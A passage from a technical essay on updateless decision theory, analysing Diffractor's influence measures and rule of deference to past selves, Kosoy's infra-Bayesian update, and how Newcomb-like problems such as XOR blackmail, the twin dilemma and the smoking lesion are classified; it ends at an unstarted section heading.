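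The rule ignores cross-branch effects and the amounts at stake, so it fails in counterfactual mugging. The agent has no influence on the coin and an even chance of seeing tails, which suggests that ordinary consequences should decide and that she should keep her $10. Including the heads branch doesn't fix this, because she reaches it with probability 0.5 and has an influence of 1 there, so its limit is 0.5, the same as for tails. She should pay because heads is worth $100 and tails costs only $10, but neither limit includes these amounts. Diffractor acknowledges that a full calculation has to add up the influences on every history, weighted by probability, and calls this a mess.

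### An environment that punishes any deviation

Diffractor developed influence measures mainly to study whether an updateless agent could get stuck with a bad early plan. The worst case is an environment that rewards one exact policy and punishes all others. If the agent's prior gives this environment enough weight, the agent may follow that policy forever. Observations can't change this, because whatever the agent sees, it can still believe that deviating now would have made things go terribly at the start. Lizard World is a milder version of the same problem.

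Suppose such an environment checks all 1,023 rows in the ten-step tree and gives a good first observation only if every action matches the required one. For an agent that obeys perfectly, changing any single row would turn a guaranteed reward into a guaranteed punishment. Each row therefore has an influence of 1 on the start, and the total influence is 1,023.

Diffractor claims that the total influence on any one history can't exceed 1 in a strong locally affine environment, which rules this trap out. This is easy to show when there are two actions and two observations. Observation 1 is most likely under the policy that plays action 1 wherever the weight is positive and action 0 wherever it is negative. It is least likely under the policy that reverses every one of those actions. The two probabilities differ by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the total influence. Since two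 probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the total influence can't exceed 1.

The same bound limits how often the agent's influence on the start of the tree can decide its choices. By the rule of thumb, this happens only at histories where that influence is greater than the history's probability. The expected number of such choices is the sum of those probabilities, which is less than the sum of the influences and so at most 1. A belief about the start that the agent can never test can therefore decide at most one of its choices on average.

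But the limit applies separately to each history that a predictor might use. If Alice met a new Bob every morning, each Bob could influence how she acted that day, and over a year retrocausal effects could determine her choice many times. These effects needn't be harmful, since each morning's prediction concerns only that day's thefts. Diffractor considers the limit stricter than necessary in one respect, because total influence could be infinite over an unlimited future as long as the share of decisions it controls shrinks to zero. Diffractor also considers it too weak in another, because an agent that ends up on a very improbable branch might still defer to its early self most of the time.

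The trap's influence also depends on how often the agent already expects to disobey. An agent that expects to disobey 1% of the time at each history has an influence of only 0.99^1022, or about 0.000035, at each one, because it will almost certainly break the rule somewhere else anyway. The total across all 1,023 histories is about 0.035. The trap is therefore strongest for an agent that already obeys the rule almost perfectly. The bound rests on an assumption about the environment that a real predictor need not satisfy, so it doesn't show that traps are impossible or even rare.

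### The Surprise Game

Local affineness makes the chance of each next observation simple, but the agent's overall utility can still depend on its actions in a complicated way. Diffractor illustrates this with the Surprise Game. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, for a reward of 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. If the agent fights with probability *p*, the monster is prepared with probability *p*.

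Each of these chances changes in a straight line with *p*, but winning requires the agent to fight and the monster to be unprepared, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). The average utility is

0.5 × (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*².

The agent's average utility is highest when it fights with probability *p* = 1/4, which gives 9/16. An agent that never fights gets 1/2, and one that always fights gets 0. A CDT agent that treats the monster's preparation as settled would fight whenever it thought the monster was less than 50% likely to be prepared. Its only stable policy is *p* = 1/2, which also gives an average utility of 1/2, so it does no better than an agent that never fights.

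Dai's two copies of a UDT1.0 agent can still fail to coordinate with each other in a locally affine environment. Suppose the first observation is 1 with probability *p*, and the next observation brings the prize with probability 1 − *q* after a 1 and *q* after a 0. Each step is affine, but the overall chance of the prize is again *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

Diffractor's method of small improvements can recalculate the derivative at each step. A cruder method is to calculate the derivative once, at the policy the agent expects to follow, and then take whichever action the derivative indicates is better. In the Surprise Game, an agent using this cruder method fights if it thinks its chance of fighting is below 1/4 and plays safe if it thinks the chance is higher. If it forms its beliefs by logical induction, Diffractor expects them to settle close to 1/4, because any other estimate would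 prove wrong. The agent would then fight about a quarter of the time without using random numbers.

This works only if the monster can't predict the agent's choices any better than the agent can. A monster that could predict each choice would be prepared every time the agent fought. The agent would then get 0.5 three times out of four and nothing the other time, for an average of 0.375, which is worse than never fighting.

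The same method could leave Alice with either policy. If she thinks her chance of pursuing a thief is below 27%, the derivative favours letting him go, which confirms her low estimate. If she thinks it is above 27%, she pursues, which confirms her high estimate. So she might keep letting thieves take her money because she expects to. Diffractor hopes that small improvements will rarely get stuck like this when a policy has a huge number of adjustable rows. Alice's case doesn't refute that hope, because only one of her rows matters. But extra rows would help her only if changing some of them made a little more pursuit worthwhile.

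## Whose beliefs should judge each effect

Alice's influence on Bob has been fixed so far. Both before and after the theft, she believes that being ready to pursue a thief cuts the chance of a theft from 0.5 to 0.02. A real agent would have to estimate these probabilities, and her estimates would change as she learned more. Her earlier and later selves could then disagree about what her decision influences, and she would have to choose whose estimates to use. Diffractor gives a different answer for causal, retrocausal and cross-branch effects.

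### Plannable and unplanned observations

Diffractor defines an observation as any data that can affect what the agent does. A plannable observation is one she can prepare for by writing a row in her policy table. An unplanned observation is one she reacts to without such a row, because she couldn't write one or didn't. Bob's theft is plannable, but Alice also reacts to an unplanned observation, her estimate that her readiness to pursue him cuts the chance of a theft by 48 percentage points. A different estimate might have led her to act differently, but her table has no row for this one.

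She could add rows for her estimates, but to fill them in well she would need to estimate things like how her action on a day when she believes the figure is 48 points affects a day when she believes it is 10. The table has no row for that estimate either. However large she makes the table, it won't cover some of the information she used to fill it in. UDT1.1 avoids the problem only by assuming that the agent knows from the start how the environment responds to every policy.

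Diffractor's fuller setting drops this assumption. At each history, the agent has an epistemic state that includes her estimates of utilities, of her own policy, and of how her actions affect the chances of observations elsewhere. The setting has no true environment that could settle a disagreement between two of these states. Early on, the agent may know which procedure she will follow later but not what it will lead her to do, because she doesn't know what estimates she will feed into it.

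Later beliefs have an obvious advantage. Suppose a $10 prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An agent who must choose now can expect $5, while one who can find out first can expect $10. In general, for any payoff *f* that depends on an unknown state *x* and an action *y*,

max over *y* of *E*[*f*(*x*, *y*)] ≤ *E*[max over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*)].

An agent following a policy table can also get the full $10 if the table has a row for each thing she might find out. If she finds out through a calculation she hadn't planned for, she can get the full amount only by waiting. But when a predictor responds to the table itself, a plan made in advance can earn more than waiting. Diffractor wants an agent that uses what it learns later and still never does worse than if it had committed in advance to an action for each observation it could have planned for.

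### The rule of deference

The proposed rule is to judge each effect by the beliefs of the most recent self who could still have made a useful commitment and had not yet seen that effect. For a causal effect, that is the present self. For a retrocausal effect, it is the past self whom the decision affects. For a cross-branch effect, it is the latest self who did not yet know which branch she would enter.

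Suppose Ruth borrows a friend's car on Monday and returns it on Friday. He lends it only because he predicts that she will help him move house on Saturday. He is leaving the country after the move, and nobody else will ever hear whether she helped. On Saturday, she uses her current beliefs to judge how much effort helping will take, since that is a causal effect. To judge the effect on the loan, she uses what she believed on Monday, before he decided. This effect gives her a reason to help if she thought then that he could predict her well, but not if she thought he would lend his car to anyone who asked, even if she now thinks he is a good judge of character.

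Under the rule, an agent in counterfactual mugging judges a policy of paying by her beliefs just before the coin toss. Suppose she had always assumed the coin was fair, but shortly before the toss worked out from its shape that it lands tails 95% of the time. By her original beliefs, the policy is worth $45. By her beliefs just before the toss, it is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −$4.50, so she refuses. The rule therefore lets her use much of what she has learned, and excludes only what she learned too late for a commitment to help. In the version with a digit of pi, she uses her beliefs from before she calculated the digit.

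### The selves the rule passes over

Ruth could instead ask any of four other selves about the loan, and Diffractor has a reason against each.

If she uses her beliefs from Wednesday, when she already had the car, the loan gives her no reason to help. On Monday, when a commitment could still have won her the loan, she would not have wanted her later self to reason like that. A month earlier, she would have preferred to wait until Monday to decide, when she would know more about her friend and could still commit in time. On Sunday she may know better whether helping was worthwhile, but she doesn't have those beliefs on Saturday.

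The last candidate is the Ruth whose friend refused her the car, but there may be no fact about what she would believe. This problem is clearest in mathematics, where nothing determines what an agent would think if the digits of pi were different. That Ruth also isn't part of this Ruth's past, so she could never have bound this Ruth with a promise.

A causal decision theorist won't accept the reason for setting aside Wednesday's beliefs, because it assumes that what Ruth would have wanted on Monday should guide her on Saturday. That assumption is also what is in dispute in Parfit's hitchhiker. If an agent already accepts the case for acting on commitments, the rule specifies which commitments to act on, but it adds no new argument for accepting that case.

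### A promise that costs more than expected

The rule adds the past self's estimate of one effect to the present self's estimate of another and chooses the action with the highest total. The agent therefore defers to her past self on one effect, but her present estimate of the other can outweigh it. Diffractor calls the resulting constraints soft.

Suppose the car is worth $300 to Ruth, and on Monday she expects Saturday's work to take time she values at $50. The loan would then leave her $250 better off on balance. She also believes that each extra percentage point of reliability raises her chance of getting the loan by one percentage point, so the retrocausal term in favour of helping is $250.

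On Saturday she wakes up tired and puts the cost of helping at $120, but she helps anyway. If someone unexpectedly offers her $2,000 for a day's work, she breaks her promise, because $2,000 is more than $250. But if a removal firm would carry the boxes for $180 and her friend doesn't mind who carries them, she takes the job and pays the firm, because keeping the promise this way costs her less than $250.

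On Monday, Ruth would have approved of all three choices. If such a job offer turns up on one Saturday in a hundred, being ready to accept it and leave her friend without help earns her about $20 on average. It also lowers her chance of a loan by one percentage point, which costs her $2.50 on average. In Diffractor's own higher-stakes comparison, a promise made to save one life need not hold when the whole world is at stake, but the agent should still keep it if she can also save the world with the loss of less than one extra life.

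This flexibility depends on Ruth's estimates on Saturday being reasonable. If she tends to exaggerate how burdensome chores are, she will break promises she should have kept.

### Correcting for a later self's mistakes

Diffractor gives a general argument for leaving decisions to a later self. Let *F*(*A*) be the later self's estimate of the value of action *A*. The later self picks the action with the highest estimate, which is at least as high as *F*(*A*) for any *A*. So the early self should expect waiting to be worth at least *E*[*F*(*A*)] for every *A*. If *E*[*F*(*A*)] is also at least as high as her own estimate of the value of deciding on *A* now, for every *A*, then waiting is at least as good as anything she could choose now.

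According to Diffractor, a logical inductor will accept this argument in the limit, given some assumptions in which "all the interesting philosophy is hiding". The first steps are elementary. Diffractor considers the last assumption the most doubtful, that deciding on *A* now is worth no more than the later self can be expected to think *A* is worth.

It fails against an opponent who can see commitments but can't predict choices. Suppose an agent and such an opponent are driving toward a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. The opponent will give way if he sees the agent commit to driving on, and otherwise he will keep going. Crossing first is worth 10 to her, giving way is worth 0, and a collision is worth −20. If she commits now, she gets 10. If she waits, he keeps going, so her later self will value driving on at −20 and give way. Her early estimate of the value of driving on is 30 higher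 than the estimate she expects to make later, and she gets 10 less by waiting.

The fourth group of terms in Diffractor's decision rule corrects for gaps like this one, which the past self expects and the later self would ignore. On the bridge, the correction helps only if the rival can foresee that the agent will apply it. Otherwise he keeps going, and a correction of 30 would lead her to drive into him. Diffractor describes these terms only in words, so it is unclear how they would apply in that case.

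The assumption also fails when the past self expects the later self's estimates to be wrong for some other reason. Suppose Ruth knows on Monday that she exaggerates the cost of Saturday chores by $200. When she wakes up and puts the cost at $300, Monday's Ruth would want her to correct this to $100 and help. She would still take the $2,000 job.

The retrocausal, cross-branch and correction terms all depend on influence measures. An agent who thinks predictors rarely matter, and who keeps her total influence on other histories within limits, will therefore make most of her decisions based only on their causal effects.

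Diffractor found the fourth group while trying to prove a result about the rule as a whole. The result is that, whatever procedure an agent already runs at a given history, running UDT1.01 there slightly more often does at least as well as running any other procedure slightly more often. This depends on strong assumptions, which Diffractor left to discuss in a later part of the unfinished series. The result also covers only small changes at one history, so it doesn't help an Alice who expects to let thieves go.

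### Questions a past self never considered

On Monday, Ruth did not consider what she should do if someone offered her $2,000 on Saturday. A rule that puts questions to a past self must treat that self's beliefs as a procedure for answering new questions, since no list of opinions could cover them all. But working out an answer takes thought, and too much thought would give the past self the later self's knowledge.

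Diffractor's compromise allows the past self thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. This gives the counterfactual mugging with digits of pi a dividing line between paying and refusing, which it otherwise lacks. A question about the trillionth digit is only slightly longer than one about the thousandth, so the past self gets only slightly more time, far too little to compute the digit, and the agent pays. If Omega instead says that it would have rewarded her had 206,892,346 been odd, she can see that the number is even almost as soon as she hears it, so she keeps her money.

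The line depends on how Omega phrases the question. If Omega spent months identifying a digit's position by reciting "one plus one plus one", the agent would have months to compute the digit and would refuse to pay. Diffractor considers this reasonable, because an agent can't be expected to decide well with less thought than it takes to understand the problem.

Building such a past self is harder. A logical inductor sets its probabilities like prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical statements. In the standard design, a bet on one statement can depend on the price of any other, so finding one price requires working out all of them. In Diffractor's modified design, a statement's price depends only on the prices of statements of the same length or shorter, set on the same day or earlier. Each price then requires only a finite calculation, even though the inductor can price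 infinitely many statements.

In the standard market, a program can profit if today's estimate of expected utility is lower than today's forecast of tomorrow's estimate, and its bets push the two together. The restriction in the modified market rules out many such bets, because they use the price of a longer statement to correct the price of a shorter one. Diffractor had relied on such a bet to argue that an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow the new rule, and reports no replacement for it.

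Estimates of influence are also a problem, because a program can push a price to an extreme while risking very little money. Market prices may then imply that thousands of decisions all have large effects on the past. An agent who believed this could keep following a bad early plan indefinitely. Diffractor suggests auctions in which a program would have to stake real money to claim that a decision matters, but has not worked out how to run them. The decision rule and the logical inductor therefore remain separate.

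### An update on which both selves agree

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian updating rule makes an agent dynamically consistent, meaning that her earlier self never wants to restrict her later self's choices. When she reaches history *h*, she keeps its probability λ = *P*(*h*), her forecast of what may follow, and *b*, the part of her expected utility that comes from never reaching *h*. She scores each option as λ × *E*[*U* given *h*] + *b*. This equals the prior expected utility she would have calculated at the start, so both selves rank her options the same way. Diffractor remarks that the rule turns dynamic consistency from something almost unattainable into a surprisingly trivial theorem.

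Two problems show what λ and *b* contribute. Suppose Parfit's traveller assigns utility 0.5 to surviving with her money, 0.4 to surviving without it and 0 to dying. If her hypothesis gives a separate forecast for each policy, in the city she scores paying at 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing at 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Paying scores higher because of λ, the retrocausal part. In counterfactual mugging, λ is 0.5 for both policies, and paying scores higher because *b*, the cross-branch part, is $50 for a payer and zero for a refuser.

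Kosoy's environments are usually ordinary ones, which respond only to actions already taken. In any one of these, nothing the agent does at *h* can change λ or *b*. Both still matter because she judges each plan by the worst environment in a set, and her action at *h* can change which environment is the worst.

In a puzzle adapted from one by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn. If it is yellow, the agent wins $90 at once. Otherwise she is told only that it isn't yellow, and she wins $90 if she correctly calls it red or black. If she plans to call black, she wins on all 60 black and yellow balls, so the plan is worth $60 whatever the mix. If she plans to call red, she wins on the red and yellow balls, so the plan is worth only $30 if there are no yellow ones. Judged by the worst case, she should plan to call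 black.

Now she hears that the ball isn't yellow. The table shows her scores under Kosoy's rule for the two extreme possibilities.

| The other 60 balls | λ | *b* | Call red | Call black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All yellow | 1/3 | $60 | $90 | $60 |
| All black | 1 | $0 | $30 | $60 |

The worst score is still $30 for red and $60 for black, so she keeps to her plan. If she had updated each possible urn in the ordinary way, dropping λ and *b*, red would be worth $90 or $30 and black $0 or $60. Red would then have the better worst case, and she would abandon her plan despite having good reason to follow it.

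In the worst-case calculation, the urn behaves somewhat like a predictor, although it doesn't contain one. If she plans to call red, the worst urn has no yellow balls, so when only the worst case counts, it is as though the urn's contents depended on her plan. In this way, a set of ordinary environments can stand in for some environments that depend on the agent's policy.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* implements Kosoy's version in a program. After each observation, the program adds the value of the newly excluded branches to *b*, then rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 scores 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 scores 1. When the agent has no uncertainty of the worst-case kind, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.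 The program handles only stateless problems with a finite number of outcomes, so it gives little evidence of how well the rule would work in a long tree of decisions.

To calculate *b*, an agent has to know how she would act on the branches she didn't enter, though she needn't yet know what she will do from *h* onwards. Diffractor's rule is meant to need only a rough estimate of the utility at stake there. Kosoy's two selves agree only because they start from the same set of environments and the same utility function. If Ruth decides on Thursday, after thinking it over, that her friend is a much worse judge of character than she supposed on Monday, she will calculate a different λ for the same policy. The updating rule doesn't specify which λ to use.

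## Cases the classification does not settle

To follow Diffractor's rule about whose beliefs to use, an agent must know which kind of effect she is dealing with. This is easy in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the driver's forecast and the lift that depends on it are both in the traveller's past, and she is the one who gains. In other problems, the forecast, the event that depends on it and the person who gains are in different places, or there is no forecast. The classifications that follow, like the positional test, are a reconstruction and don't come from Diffractor's posts.

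### Newcomb's problem with a closed box

In the original Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses. The agent's decision affects her past because the predictor had already predicted it, so by Diffractor's wording the effect is retrocausal.

The positional test instead classifies the effect as causal. The agent chooses at the root of her tree and then sees one of four sums of money, and only the chances at the history where she decides can change. The three-part formula also classifies it as causal. The agent is certain to start at the root, so the root's probability cannot change and there are no other branches. The whole gain is therefore inside the branch.

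A CDT agent would not recognise most of this as causal. If the predictor is 99% accurate, taking one box instead of both gains her $979,000 on average. She gains $980,000 because the closed box is more likely to be full, and loses the $1,000 she leaves behind. CDT counts only the $1,000. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* keeps the two apart by adding a hidden state *s*, which the agent can't see when she chooses but which may influence both her action *a* and her next observation *o*. The chance of *o* after *a* is then

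*P*(*o* | *a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*) × *P*(*s* | *a*), summed over all hidden states *s*.

In Newcomb's problem, *s* is whether the box is full. EDT uses *P*(*s* | *a*), while CDT replaces it with *P*(*s*), so the chance of a full box is the same whatever the agent does. The agent's tree has no node for *s*, so the $980,000 and the $1,000 both appear at the root and get the same label.

The two answers differ because Diffractor's wording counts everything that happened earlier as part of the agent's past, while the tree counts only what she has already observed. Anyone who prefers Diffractor's wording can add the filling of the box to the tree as an event she doesn't see. The chance of that event then changes at a node before her choice, so the effect is retrocausal under the test too.

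MacDermott and colleagues draw the closed and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem as causal graphs that differ by a single arrow. The transparent version has an arrow from the prediction to the decision because the agent can see what the predictor did. The link from her decision rule to the prediction is the same in both versions, so the label changes from causal to retrocausal only because of what she sees.

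Seeing a little can even split one effect into three. Suppose a lamp on the closed box lights up with probability 0.6 if the box is full and 0.4 if it is empty. A perfect predictor fills the box only if it forecasts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing the lamp lit. Her decision for a lit lamp then changes the chances at three places:

| Where the chance changes | What might come next | If she would take both | If she would take one | Kind of effect |
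|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start | The lamp lights up | 0.4 | 0.6 | Retrocausal |
| Lamp lit | The box turns out to be full | 0 | 1 | Causal |
| Lamp unlit | The box turns out to be full | 0 | 1 | Cross-branch |

Yet the predictor has done only one thing, which is to fill the box.

The label matters if the agent follows Diffractor's rule. Suppose that yesterday, before the predictor filled the closed box, she thought its forecasts were 99% accurate. This morning, through a calculation she hadn't planned for, she works out that the predictor just tosses a coin. If the effect is causal, she uses this morning's beliefs and takes both boxes, which gets her an extra $1,000. If it is retrocausal, she uses yesterday's beliefs and takes only the closed box. The reasoning behind the rule in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* seems to support using yesterday's beliefs, since a commitment made this morning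 comes too late to influence the forecast, but by her current beliefs this costs her $1,000.

### Counterfactual mugging with a sealed envelope

Diffractor describes counterfactual mugging without specifying when Omega makes its forecast. Suppose Omega makes the forecast before the coin toss and seals $100 in an envelope if it expects the agent to pay on tails. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives her the envelope. If it lands tails, Omega keeps the envelope and asks her for $10.

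When the coin lands tails, a payer has a full envelope in her past because Omega predicted that she would pay, which fits the definition of a retrocausal effect. She would also have been $100 better off had the coin landed heads, again because of a prediction. That fits the definition of a cross-branch effect, unless the predictor itself has to be in the other course of events. By the positional test, the effect is only cross-branch. She never sees inside the envelope on tails, so paying changes only her chance of finding $100 after heads.

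In a variant of this case, the envelope is transparent and Omega shows it to her before the toss. If it is empty, the game ends. Her chance of seeing a full envelope is 1 if she would pay on tails and 0 if she would not. Once she has seen a full envelope, she is certain to get $100 on heads, so her decision changes nothing on the heads branch after the toss. The test now classifies the effect as retrocausal.

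Very little else has changed from the ordinary version. A policy of paying is still worth $45, an agent who pays on tails still gets nothing for her $10, and only the agent on heads gains. Someone who refuses in the ordinary version because the coin has already landed tails can give the same reason here, but she now also has to explain away the fact that a perfect predictor never lets a refuser reach the toss.

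Whether the effect is labeled cross-branch or retrocausal can again change whether the agent pays. Suppose that after Omega seals the opaque envelope, but before the toss, she works out that the coin lands tails 95% of the time. If the effect is cross-branch, she uses that estimate and refuses to pay. If it is retrocausal, she uses her beliefs from before the sealing, when she thought the coin was fair, and pays.

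### XOR blackmail with unseen termites

Diffractor classifies XOR blackmail as retrocausal. The letter fits that description because a homeowner who would pay is much more likely to get one.

Under the positional test, the homeowner's decision has two more effects, because she learns whether she has termites only after the letter has or hasn't come. A letter means that she will certainly find termites if she would refuse to pay, and that she certainly won't if she would pay. Her decision therefore has a causal effect on what she finds after a letter. It also has a cross-branch effect on what she would find after no letter, where the chance of termites is 0 if she would refuse and 1 if she would pay. Yet the overall chance that her house has termites is 1% whatever she would do.

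The three-part formula produces equally strange amounts. Suppose she would pay with probability *p*, and the predictor forecasts payment with probability *p*, independently of how her own choice turns out. (The earlier calculation for Parfit's hitchhiker treated the driver in the same way.) Her chance of getting a letter is 0.01 + 0.98*p*. Termites cost her $100 on average under every policy, so

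*V* = −100 − 100*p* × (0.01 + 0.98*p*) = −100 − *p* − 98*p*².

The table splits the slope of this curve into its three parts, first leaving the termites out of the tree and then including them as an event she doesn't see.

| Baseline | Termites in the tree? | Inside the branch | The branch's own probability | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pays | No | +9,899 | −9,800 | −100 | −1 |
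| Never pays | Yes | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Always pays | No | +1 | +9,702 | −9,900 | −197 |
| Always pays | Yes | −99 | −98 | 0 | −197 |

An example with 10,000 homeowners, 100 of whom have termites, shows where the thousands come from. If they all refuse to pay, the predictor sends 100 letters, all to infested houses. The people who get letters lose $10,000 each, and the others lose nothing. If everyone instead pays 1% of the time, the predictor writes, on average, to 99 infested houses and 99 sound ones. The average termite bill among people with letters halves to $5,000, but nearly twice as many people get letters, and one infested house no longer gets one. There are still 100 infested houses, and the total termite bill is still $1,000,000. The only new cost is about $198 in payments to the predictor.

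This reshuffling appears in the formula as gains and losses. For an agent who never pays, the part inside the branch contributes +9,900, because sound houses raise the average among people with letters, and −1 for the money she would pay. The branch's own probability contributes −9,800, because each extra letter counts as a $10,000 loss, the old gap between people with letters and people without, even though most of the extra letters go to sound houses. The part elsewhere contributes −100 because some infested houses stop getting letters. The termite terms cancel, since 9,900 − 9,800 − 100 = 0. This leaves the $1 loss, which is a 1% chance of a letter times a payment of $100.

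When the tree includes the termites, the formula handles infested and sound houses separately, so the reshuffling disappears and the amounts make sense. An agent who always pays would lose $99 per unit of *p* on the letters she already gets and another $98 because how often she gets them changes.

The labels become more sensible too, but the homeowner can no longer tell which ones apply to her without inspecting the house. If it is sound, her decision has a retrocausal effect on the letter in her hand and a cross-branch effect on the letter she would have got with termites. If it is infested, the retrocausal effect is on the letter she got with termites, and the cross-branch effect is on the letter she would have got without them.

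### The twin in the next room

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. They choose in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because her choice has no causal effect on her twin's and she gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperation is evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

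If the agent's decision does influence her twin, the effect fits none of Diffractor's definitions. The twin is only thinking about the same problem, not forecasting anything. She isn't in the agent's past, on a branch the agent didn't reach, or in the agent's future reacting to what the agent did.

The timing of the choices doesn't settle how to classify the effect. If the twin chose an hour ago, the effect looks retrocausal, and if she will choose in an hour, it looks like an effect on the future. But neither agent's reasons depend on the timing, at least if neither of them knows it. If the rooms are so far apart that light could not get from one choice to the other, observers moving at different speeds may even disagree about which came first.

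The positional test labels the effect causal, as it does with the closed box, because in both cases the agent sees the result only after choosing. The agent chooses at the root and then receives one of four sums, the same four as in Newcomb's problem. Cooperating corresponds to taking one box, and the twin's cooperation to a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher David Lewis (1979) with showing that the two problems are equivalent.

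But this answer changes if someone paints a number on each door. Suppose the agent sees either 1 or 2 before choosing and thinks each equally likely beforehand. Her tree now has two branches, and her twin is on the other one, even though both of them exist. If she sees 1, cooperating costs her $1,000 on that branch and gives $1,000,000 to whoever sees 2. With each branch weighted by one half, the effects of cooperating are −$500 within her branch, $0 through the branch's own probability and +$500,000 on the other branch. The case now looks like counterfactual mugging, with the cost on one branch and the benefit on another, but it doesn't need a predictor because the rules of the game give her twin the money when she cooperates.

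The classification applies to a twin's choice only if the agent influences that choice, which depends on what it means to change her policy. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version in which the agent and her opponent are programs with identical source code. On a physical reading, changing the agent's policy changes only what the code has compiled into on her own machine. Her opponent is unaffected, and the two match only because they were compiled from the same code. On a logical reading, changing her policy changes what the code compiles into everywhere, including on her opponent's machine. An updateless CDT agent can take one box in transparent Newcomb without choosing between the readings, because they agree about that case. She does have to choose when she faces her twin, because the physical reading gives her no reason to cooperate.

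A policy-selection environment can easily represent the logical reading. Cooper and colleagues call anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a "dependant", and describe each one by a function that takes her policy and returns the dependant's. A predictor's function may be noisy or distorted, while a copy's function returns her policy unchanged. If the agent cooperates with probability *p*, so does her twin, and the agent's average payoff is 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*), the same as in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The verbal definitions, unlike the mathematics, require a prediction as well as dependence. To cover the twin, they would have to drop that condition and add a fourth kind of effect, on other parts of the agent's own course of events.

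### The smoking lesion

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. Nothing predicts her decision, so by Diffractor's wording the decision has no retrocausal or cross-branch effect.

The positional test can't confirm this, because it starts from an environment that someone has already written down. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion, and that smokers then get cancer with probability 0.892 and non-smokers with probability 0.108. If the environment uses these as the agent's chances of cancer under each policy, smoking costs her $784,000 in expected survival and gains her $1,000. The test will label the cancer effect causal, because she gets the diagnosis after she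 chooses. That label is wrong, since philosophers designed the case so that smoking doesn't cause cancer. If the environment instead gives her the same chance of cancer under both policies, there is no effect to label.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* encounters the same difficulty with Leonard Savage's decision theory, which needs a probability for each outcome given each action. CDT and EDT supply different probabilities, so the description of the environment already determines how the agent should act. The paper also replaces the lesion in the smoking lesion problem with a parasite that makes people fond of cats, on the grounds that everyone now knows smoking causes cancer. The agent must then decide whether to stroke a kitten. This decision meets the paper's structural condition for a Newcomb-like problem, that the action be evidence about something it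 doesn't cause, just as the choice of boxes does in Newcomb's problem.

Separating them therefore requires a stricter condition than the presence of a predictor. Suppose an insurer scans people for the lesion, forecasts that those who have it will smoke, and raises their premiums before they decide. The insurer is a predictor and is usually right, but it would have made the same forecast if the agent had thought the matter over and decided not to smoke. The scan doesn't model how she decides, so on Yudkowsky and Soares's account her decision has no retrocausal effect on the premium.

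Adding an observation can also remove the correlation. If the lesion works by giving people a craving, an agent who notices her craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none. An EDT agent can then smoke. But the same reasoning led Eells to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it is little use to anyone who favors EDT because it takes one box and gets the million.

### Choices that make the labels definite

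Even Parfit's hitchhiker can be labelled retrocausal or cross-branch depending on which outcome is assigned zero utility, because making one branch more likely makes others less likely. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, retrocausal effects show up in Kosoy's λ, here the chance of reaching the city, and cross-branch effects in *b*, the expected utility from never reaching it. Suppose the driver is 99% accurate, the fare is $10,000 and the hitchhiker values her life at $1,000,000. If dying counts as 0, *b* is 0 for payers and refusers alike, and the whole benefit of being a payer comes through λ. If surviving with all her money counts as 0 and dying as −$1,000,000, *b* is −$10,000 for a payer and −$990,000 for a refuser, so the benefit appears in *b*, as though it were cross-branch. The two scales describe the same preferences, and the payer is ahead by the same amount on both.

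The three-part formula doesn't have this problem, because it compares what the agent can expect on a branch with what she can expect elsewhere, and adding a constant to every outcome leaves the difference alone. The remaining ambiguities need decisions from whoever is applying the labels:

1. Which chances vary with the agent's policy. This determines whether the lesion belongs in the problem at all, and whether the twin's choice counts as something the agent influences.
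2. Which events go into the tree. Including events the agent can't see makes the closed box retrocausal and gets rid of the spurious effects on termites. The tree also has to specify whether a copy's observations form another of the agent's branches.
3. Which row of the policy is changing. With the lamp on the box, the decision for a lit lamp matters to the predictor and the decision for an unlit one doesn't.
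4. What the label locates. It could be the forecast, the first chance that changes or the person who gains.
5. Which baseline the agent starts from, if the labels are to come with amounts.

The best answer to the fourth depends on what the label is for. Applying Diffractor's rule about beliefs requires knowing the time of the forecast, because the rule depends on when a commitment could still have helped. Calculating expected utility requires knowing the node where a probability changes. Who gets the money is probably the most useful thing to know when guessing whether someone who pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker will also pay Omega.

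## Other ways to sort the same problems

Diffractor's labels depend on where an effect occurs in the agent's tree of observations. Other researchers have sorted the same problems without that tree. Some sort the hypotheses an agent might hold about her environment, and others sort the problems or the decision theories that solve them. Several of these schemes split retrocausal problems into more than one class, and one puts a retrocausal problem in the same class as a cross-branch one.

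### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

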